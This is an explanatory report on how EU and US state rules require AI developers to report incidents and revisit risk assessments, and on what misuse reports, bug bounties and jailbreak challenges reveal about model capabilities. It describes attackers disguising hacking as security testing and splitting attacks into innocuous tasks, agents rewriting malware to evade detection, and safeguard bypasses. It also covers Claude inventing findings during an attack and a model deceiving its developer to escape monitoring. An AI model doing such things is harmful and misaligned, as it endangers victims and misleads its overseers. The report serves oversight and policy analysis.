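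- The model's capabilities, tendencies, tools or access have changed materially or will do so, for example through further training or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- Serious incidents or near misses have involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments cast serious doubt on the earlier evaluations, materially improve evaluation methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

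The last example covers the hypothetical hacking model, because its later score of 45 suggests that the original assessment was wrong. The example about incidents also covers events at other companies, so one attack could oblige several developers with similar models to update their reports. Near misses, which could have become serious incidents, count here even though developers do not have to report them separately.

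To satisfy this duty, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, including model evaluations, and not just rewrite the report. It may reuse any parts of the previous assessment that are still appropriate. The old capability results may still be usable if attackers only got past a classifier, but reusing them would be hard to defend if the attackers got more out of the model than the developer's own testers had. The Code requires testers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, so a known group's methods set the minimum for the next test.

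The deadline for all this is only "a reasonable amount of time". The Code is stricter when the developer itself changes a model, and requires the developer to finish the assessment before releasing the change. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, with the exemptions that OpenAI adopted. One exemption applies if the model's "capabilities, propensities, and/or affordances" have not changed. The "and/or" leaves it unclear whether all three must be unchanged, which may explain why OpenAI mentions only capabilities.

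The AI Office normally receives an updated report within five business days of the signatory approving it. The public may see only a summary, which the signatory publishes if it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. If a serious incident or near miss suggests that any model's risks are unacceptable, the signatory must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed that framework.

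### What the AI Office can demand and test

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can evaluate a model itself even if the developer has not conceded that its justification has failed. *Article 92*, in the Commission's online edition of the Act, allows this when the developer's information is insufficient to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

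A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel's members can issue an alert, after which the Commission may request information, evaluate the model or request measures. Researchers with a worrying result might therefore get a government to test the model if they can persuade the panel.

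*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how these tests work. The Commission can demand access to the model's weights and to everything the developer's employees can use. It can also make the developer turn off logging to keep the tests confidential. Developers who saw the questions might train later models to pass them.

Under *Article 93*, the Commission may request mitigation measures after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

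The maximum fine under *Article 101* is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing.

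The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

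Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's (2026) account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said its requests to developers covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

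These are still questions, not Commission tests or fines, so developers do not yet know how strictly the AI Office will interpret "materially undermined". The Office's capacity may also limit what it can do. When the Commission published the Code, the experts who had led the drafting of its safety chapter called for the Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

### California, New York and Illinois

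SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

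The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

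A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or one of several other crimes without meaningful human oversight.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. They must update it annually, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) notes, and publish material changes within 30 days. All developers under the law must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They therefore do not have to publish a new report after a finding about an unchanged model, even if the finding contradicts the last report.

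California's SB 53 does not require a new capability evaluation after an incident. The law firm Fisher Phillips writes in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* that the law has "no rigid testing regime". An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required extensive testing before and after launch, but the governor vetoed it. SB 53 does require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a company that promises to retest after an incident can break the law by failing to do so. The state's attorney general enforces the penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025).

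New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. The state has already revised the act, and its definition of a critical safety incident now closely follows California's. The act gives developers much less time to report than California's law does, but it does not require them to retest a model.

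Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits examine the developer and don't evaluate its models' capabilities. An auditor might discover that a company had broken its promise to retest a model, but that could be many months after the incident.

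The table compares the EU rules with the two state laws that set the clearest reporting deadlines.

| Law | Report an incident | Update a document | Test the model again | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as applied through the Code | 2 to 15 days | Model Report, within a "reasonable" time and, with exemptions, every six months | Yes, as far as earlier results no longer hold | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
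| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | Framework, reviewed yearly; material changes within 30 days | No, unless the developer's framework promises it | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Published framework | No, unless the developer's framework promises it | $1 million for a first violation |

### An attack on a hospital

In this invented case, a criminal group breaks into a European hospital's network on 3 February 2027. It steals patient records and disables the appointment system for three days, at a cost of €20 million. Nobody dies. On 1 March, a large American developer discovers that the group used one of its released models to write the code for the break-in. Members of the group chose the target and directed each step. The developer has signed the EU Code, and its model is large enough for all these laws to apply.

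Under the Code, the first report of a serious cyberattack is due within five days, by 6 March. The two-day deadline for critical infrastructure probably does not apply, because the hospital restored its system and the disruption was not irreversible. If the incident is still unresolved, the developer should update the AI Office within four weeks of the first report.

The company would have only a weak argument that it has nothing to report. In draft guidance on a different group of AI systems, the European Commission (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident as one that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack is not on the list, and the Act's definitions take precedence over the Code's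 wording. But the theft of patient records probably involves a breach of data protection rules, and the €20 million loss may count as serious harm to property. The argument would be stronger if the group had entered the network and left without taking or damaging anything.

The developer must also decide whether the attack materially undermined its reasons for accepting the model's risks. If it released the model with light safeguards because its testers believed the model could not help with such a break-in, the attack casts doubt on that conclusion, and the old test results are no longer sufficient. If it already knew about this ability and relied on classifiers to block such requests, the safeguards failed. It would need to test them again but might not need new capability evaluations. The Code sets no deadline for completing the tests in either case.

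California would probably not require a report. The attack caused no deaths or injuries, its cost was far below $1 billion, and the group neither stole the model's weights nor caused its developer to lose control of it. Even if 60 patients had died, exceeding the limit of 50, the attack could still fall outside the definition of a catastrophic risk. A cyberattack meets that definition only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the attackers directed the model throughout.

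New York's definition is similar, so the outcome there would be the same. The outcome in Illinois would depend on how closely its definition follows the other two. If the attack did qualify, the developer would have to report it by about 4 March in New York and by 16 March in California. Under the California and New York laws, then, the developer could leave the model's rating unchanged without considering the attack, unless its own framework promised a review.

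### Harms and models the laws may miss

California's threshold applies to each incident separately, so many smaller incidents do not together count as a catastrophe. If criminals used a model in 1,000 separate break-ins that each caused $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but each break-in would still be far below the threshold. The EU has no such minimum, and the Code allows developers to combine similar incidents in one report. A pattern of small attacks can also be a reason to update a Model Report, because it may show that people are using the model in a new way.

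A published study or a jailbreak that has harmed nobody is not a reportable incident under the EU, California or New York rules. In the EU, the developer may still have to update its Model Report and run new tests. In California and New York, what the developer must do depends on its framework.

The AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* concludes that Article 55 may not cover the main model behind the breach, because OpenAI never released it. Lawyers cited by Constantin also say that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

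The rules may also cover models that have not been released. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use, and the Code covers a model's whole life, including the period before release. But these provisions may apply only to models that eventually reach the market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to models used in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that helps run a public chatbot could qualify even if no customer can use it directly. It is less clear whether an experimental model would qualify because it escaped from a test and copied another company's files.

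California's law applies more clearly to internal models. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, and must send the state summaries of their assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. They must also report incidents involving unreleased models, but the high threshold for harm still applies. If an unreleased model broke into another company's systems without injuring anyone or causing enormous losses, its developer might have nothing to report in California and could argue that the EU Act did not apply. The main exception is that California requires developers to report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt.

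## What do reports of malicious use reveal about a model's capabilities?

Most misuse of AI models falls far below the level of harm at which California and New York require a report. The public usually learns of it from threat-intelligence reports by developers and security firms. Real attackers choose their own targets, tools and methods, so evaluators can learn things from these reports that their tests would miss.

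### How investigators produce a report

An investigation may start with an automated alert or an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a case in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. In another case, the company acted on a tip from a group that tracks Wagner, the Russian mercenary organisation. OpenAI (2025) found that someone had reportedly used the email address behind a ChatGPT account to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or installing malicious software.

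Investigators next look for connected accounts and try to identify who runs them. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, partly through their shared hosting. Knowing who the user is also helps investigators judge the model's capabilities, because help that lets a skilled spy work faster may be useless to a beginner. Investigators used to treat an attacker's skill as a clue to identity, but Anthropic says they no longer can, since AI lets individuals run operations that once needed a team. An investigator who sees an advanced attack therefore can't easily tell whether AI saved an expert some time or gave a novice a new ability.

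The developer then bans the accounts and may share its findings with victims, the authorities and other AI companies. Bans do not always last, and the operator of the platform behind the virus request regained access within days.

Reports of misuse can be published long after the activity took place. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so some cases were about nine months old. The company also chose its most notable and novel cases, so nobody can use them to estimate how common dangerous use is. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of which were ordinary civilian science.

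### What investigators can and cannot see

A developer can usually read the prompts and answers on its own service, so it can establish what its model produced. It can't see the parts of an attack that use another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers may use different models at different stages of one operation. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said this leaves his team with "just a glimpse" of how a group uses any single model, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025).

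Attackers can also hide on a service that the developer monitors. The platform behind the virus request used an arrangement under which the provider does not retain customers' data. In another of Anthropic's cases, a hacktivist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, the codes that give paying customers access to a model, so the activity blended in with those customers' traffic.

A security firm that investigates a break-in, by contrast, can examine the malware and the damage but rarely the prompts. Neither kind of investigator sees the attempts that failed elsewhere or the misuse that nobody detected. The evidence can therefore make a model look more reliable than it is if only successful attacks come to light, or less capable than it is if the best attackers avoid detection.

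### From use to a capability threshold

Suppose a gang that used to break into four companies a month starts using a model and now breaks into twelve. The account records show that the gang used the model. If they also show that the model wrote the code that got the gang into those companies, the model was useful.

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers caused with AI than without it. Suppose a gang went from four break-ins a month to twelve after it started using a model. The uplift is eight break-ins a month, provided nothing else about the gang changed. But if the gang could have reached ten with another developer's model, the counterfactual uplift is only two. Investigators almost never know how many break-ins the gang would have managed with the other model, although controlled trials can estimate it.

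Even a reliable figure for uplift would not show whether a model is above a threshold, because each threshold specifies a particular ability or kind of user. OpenAI's High biological threshold concerns help for novices, so a model can help trained virologists without reaching it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting software flaws that are useful to attackers.

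For an ability of that kind, evaluators can sometimes skip the question of uplift. If the records show that a model carried out a whole attack on a well-defended network, it has the ability, even if a rival's model could have done the same. A misuse report can therefore prove that a model has an ability but can rarely rule one out.

### A Chinese espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company confirmed a handful of break-ins.

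The operators told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to attack. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

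That estimate describes how the group divided the work, but it doesn't measure how much more the group achieved by using AI. A well-resourced group might have broken into the same organisations by hand, using the same open-source tools. Anthropic argues that such AI systems can now do the work of whole teams of experienced hackers, but it did not compare the campaign with anything the group had done before.

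The case is better evidence of what Claude could do with little help. The operators may have kept approval for themselves just to stay in control, so their approvals do not show that Claude needed guidance. They did have to check its results, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

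Outsiders can do little to check the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic named no victims and published no network addresses or malware fingerprints for other security teams to compare with their own records. Its September 2026 report did include such details for several cases, but a user on X quoted by The National (2026) still complained that the company's statements "cannot be verified". Technical details only partly answer that complaint, because they can confirm that an attack happened but not how much of the work Claude did.

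### Familiar attacks with OpenAI's models

OpenAI's phishing case involved a cluster of accounts that showed signs of links to Chinese intelligence. The operators used ChatGPT for help with phishing and writing scripts. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and critics of the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI noted an overlap with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described, so the evidence for the campaign does not depend on OpenAI alone.

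OpenAI concluded that its model had not given these attackers novel offensive capabilities. According to IT Brew (2025), it concluded the same about attackers throughout its report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The report found that attackers generally added AI to their existing ways of working. This evidence shows that they found the model useful, but not how they would have managed without it.

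An attacker who learns nothing new from a model could still use it to write ten times as many convincing messages, in languages the attacker doesn't speak. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is partly about scale, so a finding that attackers gained no new techniques is not enough to determine whether a model has reached it.

Attackers who use a monitored service also risk being detected. In a separate malware case, OpenAI judged the program's features "not particularly novel" and said the developer's use of its models had helped it identify the threat early. If the developer had run a model on a private computer, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine. The chance of detection affects the overall risk of offering a model, but not the assessment of its capabilities.

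### A software flaw that criminals exploited with AI

In May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the first "zero-day" exploit that it believes attackers developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. This one let anyone with a valid password skip the second login check on a popular tool for managing computer systems. According to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), criminals planned to use it against many targets, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first and working with the tool's maker.

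Google did not have the prompts, so it inferred the use of AI from the attackers' code, which had a textbook structure, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped find and exploit the flaw, but did not believe the model was its own Gemini.

The comments are good evidence that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the program. Google also argues that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the software's logic, which language models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but it doesn't show which model the criminals used, so developers can't tell from this case whether they have rated one of their own models too low.

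Writing style may also become a less reliable sign of AI use. Axios reported that one scam network had asked ChatGPT to remove the em dashes from its text to make its use of AI less obvious.

The same report has a more useful finding for evaluators, which is that attackers were experimenting with an add-on for Claude Code that contains knowledge from more than 85,000 real software flaws. Google explained that this can steer a model towards coding errors it might otherwise overlook. Evaluators can try the same method whether or not any attacker succeeded with it. If their model scores much higher than before, they will know the original test did not draw out its full ability.

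### Russian espionage and new flaws in 2026

Anthropic's leading example from 2026 is a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority.

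Claude helped at every stage, from researching targets to organising the stolen data. Its agents also checked whether security products had detected the group's malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognised it. People chose the targets, directed the break-ins and refined the agents' instructions.

The clearest gain was probably in speed. When defenders learn to recognise a piece of malware, its owners normally have to spend time building a replacement. Anthropic says capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", rebuild faster than defenders can respond. Anthropic did not measure how long the group took to rebuild malware before it had AI. Microsoft had described part of the same operation in July 2026, which supports Anthropic's account of the attack but does not establish how much of the work Claude did.

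Anthropic also says that none of the cyber operations in its report depended on an entirely novel technique. But attackers can still use familiar techniques on unknown flaws. One group, which included two Chinese undergraduates, used Claude for automated research that found several unknown flaws in a major security product, and confirmed them in its own laboratory. The hacktivist with the stolen keys used Claude to develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and broke into at least four sites with it.

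These two cases bear more directly on a capability rating than the larger espionage operation does. Finding and exploiting flaws is one of the abilities in OpenAI's High threshold, and a working exploit is hard to dismiss as an exaggeration by the model. It is still unclear how much the people contributed and whether other models would have found the same flaws.

### Estimating uplift in biological research

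Anthropic comes closest to estimating uplift directly in a case involving bird flu. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are weaker. Anthropic examined the exchanges and judged the help to be "primarily clerical" assistance with data analysis and study design.

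The company noted that this fitted its existing view that the two models cannot do expert-level biology. The agreement is reassuring only if the investigators judged the case independently of that view. If they already believed the models were weak, they may have interpreted ambiguous help as clerical, which would make the case a poor check on that belief.

In another case, a user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The application came from a laboratory that described having access to high-containment facilities. Its scientists could presumably have written one themselves, although the model's contribution looks like much more than clerical help. Anthropic does not assert that any of the researchers in its biological cases intended harm.

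These cases did affect how Anthropic judged its safeguards. Its classifier, designed to stop novices from making known weapons, did little to stop two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins. The company concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell medical from hostile purposes in such work, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological abilities is to verify who the users are. It had already strengthened the safeguards on its recent models because it could no longer be certain that the models were below the dangerous level.

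| Case | What the evidence supports | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage, 2025 | Claude could carry out most steps of a real attack; uplift unknown | Bans, better classifiers, work on early detection |
| Phishing with ChatGPT, 2025 | The attackers found the model useful; uplift unknown | Bans |
| Zero-day exploit, 2026 | An unidentified model probably helped | Google worked with the software's maker |
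| Russian espionage, 2026 | Claude was useful at every stage and probably saved time | Disruption of the activity, stronger safeguards |
| Bird flu research, 2026 | Weaker models gave limited help, by Anthropic's estimate | Ban, findings passed to safeguards teams |

Neither Anthropic's account of the Chinese campaign nor Google's May report mentioned a change to any model's capability determination. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold to reconsider. Google said more generally that it uses what it learns from misuse to improve its classifiers and models. Both companies may have reviewed their ratings privately, but readers can't tell from these reports.

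### Signals that mislead

The size of a loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The attackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that none of the other steps needed AI. A modest model can do great damage if its owner has given it access to valuable systems. The theft is a reason to examine how companies protect such tools, but it does not show that any model is more capable than it was rated.

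Several events close together can also look like an attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a common cause or a cyberattack. AI may have contributed indirectly, because organisations are hurrying to repair flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. On this evidence, a developer would have been wrong to count the outages as misuse.

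A large volume of output can come from simple tasks. A Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating app personas that sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, but Anthropic found no novel method of misuse. The French advertising agency's fake news sites published at least 8,913 articles, but most attracted little attention. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a Russian influence operation in which much of the published material was apparently the original work of researchers in Latin America who did not know who employed them.

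An investigator who relies on what users believe may even attribute results to the wrong developer, because users don't always know which model they are using. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Another group sold cheap access to "Claude" that secretly came from a different model.

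The word "threshold" may also have its own meaning in a threat report. Google titled the November 2026 edition of its report "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Mancini (2026, *Google*) explained in The Hill that the company meant a stage at which AI carries out several parts of an attack with at least one human operator involved. This stage describes how attackers work, and they can reach it by writing better software around an old model. Google's chief threat analyst said that the attacks do not rely on "groundbreaking methods" but exploit unpatched flaws faster and on a larger scale.

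Finding no misuse of a model does not show that it lacks harmful capabilities. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which are more capable than the ones the attackers used. Its safeguards greatly reduce the help those models give with harmful cyber tasks, and it limits access to some of the models. These measures may have prevented misuse, or investigators may have missed it.

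### Counts over a whole population

Threat-intelligence reports contain selected cases, so a rise in reported cases may only mean that investigators are looking harder. Counts over a whole population partly avoid this problem. By mid-November, organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

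The stable share shows that most of the newly recorded flaws have not led to attacks, but the number of attacks could still have risen. If attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in both years, they exploited fewer than 700 in 2025 and about 1,400 in 2026. The share for 2026 could also rise, because attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws.

These counts combine the work of defenders and attackers using many different models. They support the view that AI has become good at finding flaws, but a developer cannot use them to rate a particular model. To do that, the developer would need to know which flaws the model found, how much help it had, and whether anyone had turned those flaws into a working attack.

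## How do user reports, bug bounties and flaw disclosures reach a developer's evaluators?

A developer's investigators look for misuse, but customers, academics and independent security researchers have to report what they notice about a model. They usually do so through channels that companies set up for software bugs, offensive content or flaws in safeguards. Someone who finds that a model is more capable than its developer believes may have no obvious place to report it.

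### One report's path through a company

Suppose a researcher wrote the software that let the hypothetical hacking model solve 45 tasks, after its developer had recorded it solving 20. She wants to report this result to the developer, whose reporting rules resemble those of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Someone reporting a model flaw must first choose a channel. Anthropic limits its public bug bounty to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes "model content and responses" and gives an email address for jailbreaks and other safety concerns. OpenAI (2025) also excludes model behaviour from its policy on security flaws and directs people to other channels. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found that many AI researchers did not know which ones existed or which applied to their finding. If someone picks the wrong channel,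 staff may close the report as out of scope without looking at the evidence.

Staff then sort the reports by urgency and subject, a step known as triage. OpenAI (2026) describes separate teams for safety and security bounties that can pass reports to each other, but no further route to the people who evaluate models. A report can also go to a company other than the model's developer. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with Claude's help. OpenAI had a security hole to fix, but any evidence about Claude's abilities mattered mainly to Anthropic.

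Next, staff try to reproduce the result. They can often check a jailbreak by repeating a conversation, but the researcher's score of 45 depends partly on her software, her computing budget and how many attempts she allowed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know which version of a model a person used and how they accessed it, yet most reporting systems have a standard field only for the model's name. If staff repeat the test with a smaller budget and the model solves 25 tasks, they may wrongly conclude that the researcher exaggerated.

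Rules on reliability can cause a similar problem. When a researcher reports that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's AI agent, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least half the time. The rule does not apply to capability findings, but a similar rule for them would exclude important results. For example, it would exclude a finding that a model breaks into a system on 5% of attempts, even though an attacker could succeed by trying repeatedly.

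The report then goes to a team that can fix something. If the researcher got around a classifier, engineers can retrain it, confirm that it blocks her requests and close the case without ever asking whether the model did better than it had in the company's own tests. Capability evidence is probably easiest to lose here, because the problem appears solved. If she didn't get around any safeguard, there may be nothing to repair and no team responsible for the report. OpenAI's published steps for handling incidents have the same gap between the responders and the people who rate models.

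Finally, the company replies to the finder and decides what to publish. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security reports within three business days, and OpenAI aims to do the same. Neither company promises to tell the finder whether it has reconsidered a model's rating. OpenAI publishes some security flaws in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, but a finding about a model's abilities would not qualify.

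### What the bounties pay for

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. Eleven policies mentioned jailbreaks, and only three accepted them. Google rejected them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. The study lists 17 types of AI flaw that companies accept or reject, none of which is a capability the developer has underestimated.

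Anthropic and OpenAI each run several programmes. Some reward people for finding universal jailbreaks, which get a model to answer a wide range of harmful requests.

| Programme | What it rewards | Top reward | Who can take part | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, security | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Not stated in the policy | Public | No disclosure without Anthropic's written confirmation |
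| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks, tested with set biological questions | $35,000 | By application or invitation | Non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws | $172,000 with bonuses | Public | Secret until OpenAI has a fix and agrees a date |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 | Public | Not stated in the announcement |
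| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge | $50,000 | By application | Non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000, including bonuses, in November 2026. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the company had more than quadrupled typical rewards for medium, high and critical security flaws. Safety findings earn at most $7,500, according to an article by Quinn. OpenAI therefore offers a much stronger financial incentive to look for software flaws than for the safety problems covered by its public programme.

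OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. It may reward other flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to harming users and the finder can suggest "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The researcher with the hacking model would struggle to meet the last condition, because a developer can limit access to a capability or add safeguards but cannot remove it with a simple patch.

The biology programme deals more directly with a severe risk, but it is meant to test safeguards. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme ongoing and doubled the top reward. After 27 July, only GPT-5.6 was in scope, so a researcher who found a universal jailbreak in the older GPT-5.5 could no longer earn the reward.

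Anthropic has published results from two of its jailbreak challenges. In the earlier one, it recruited 183 people, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody got all ten answers with a single jailbreak. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes a later challenge with 339 participants, in which four teams earned a total of $55,000. One of the teams passed every level with a universal jailbreak.

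Both challenges are good evidence about how well the protections withstand attack. They would add to the evidence about capability only if a participant got a better answer than Anthropic's testers had.

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises such programmes as too narrow and secretive. It counted only six rewards in OpenAI's safety programme, with a recent average payment of $250, the minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the post, is that the products are robust, but OpenAI does not publish which reports it accepts or why, so outsiders cannot rule out overly strict judging. The post proposes that every developer pay for evidence that a model gives substantial help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, which would bring some capability findings into scope.

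### Amazon's report on Fable 5

Anthropic investigated model capability after one outside report in June 2026. It had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards for general use. Amazon researchers got around those safeguards and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

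The US government learned of the report and imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to exclude foreign nationals but could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had not reached the advanced hacking abilities that it restricts to Mythos 5. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but interrupts harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

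The comparison is strong evidence that these particular outputs gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about what else the bypass could have made possible, because a method that works on routine tasks might also work on harder ones. Anthropic already considered the underlying model better at hacking than any other, so the main uncertainty was about Fable 5's safeguards. The report came from a large business partner and had prompted government action, so it probably received more attention than an email from an unknown researcher would have.

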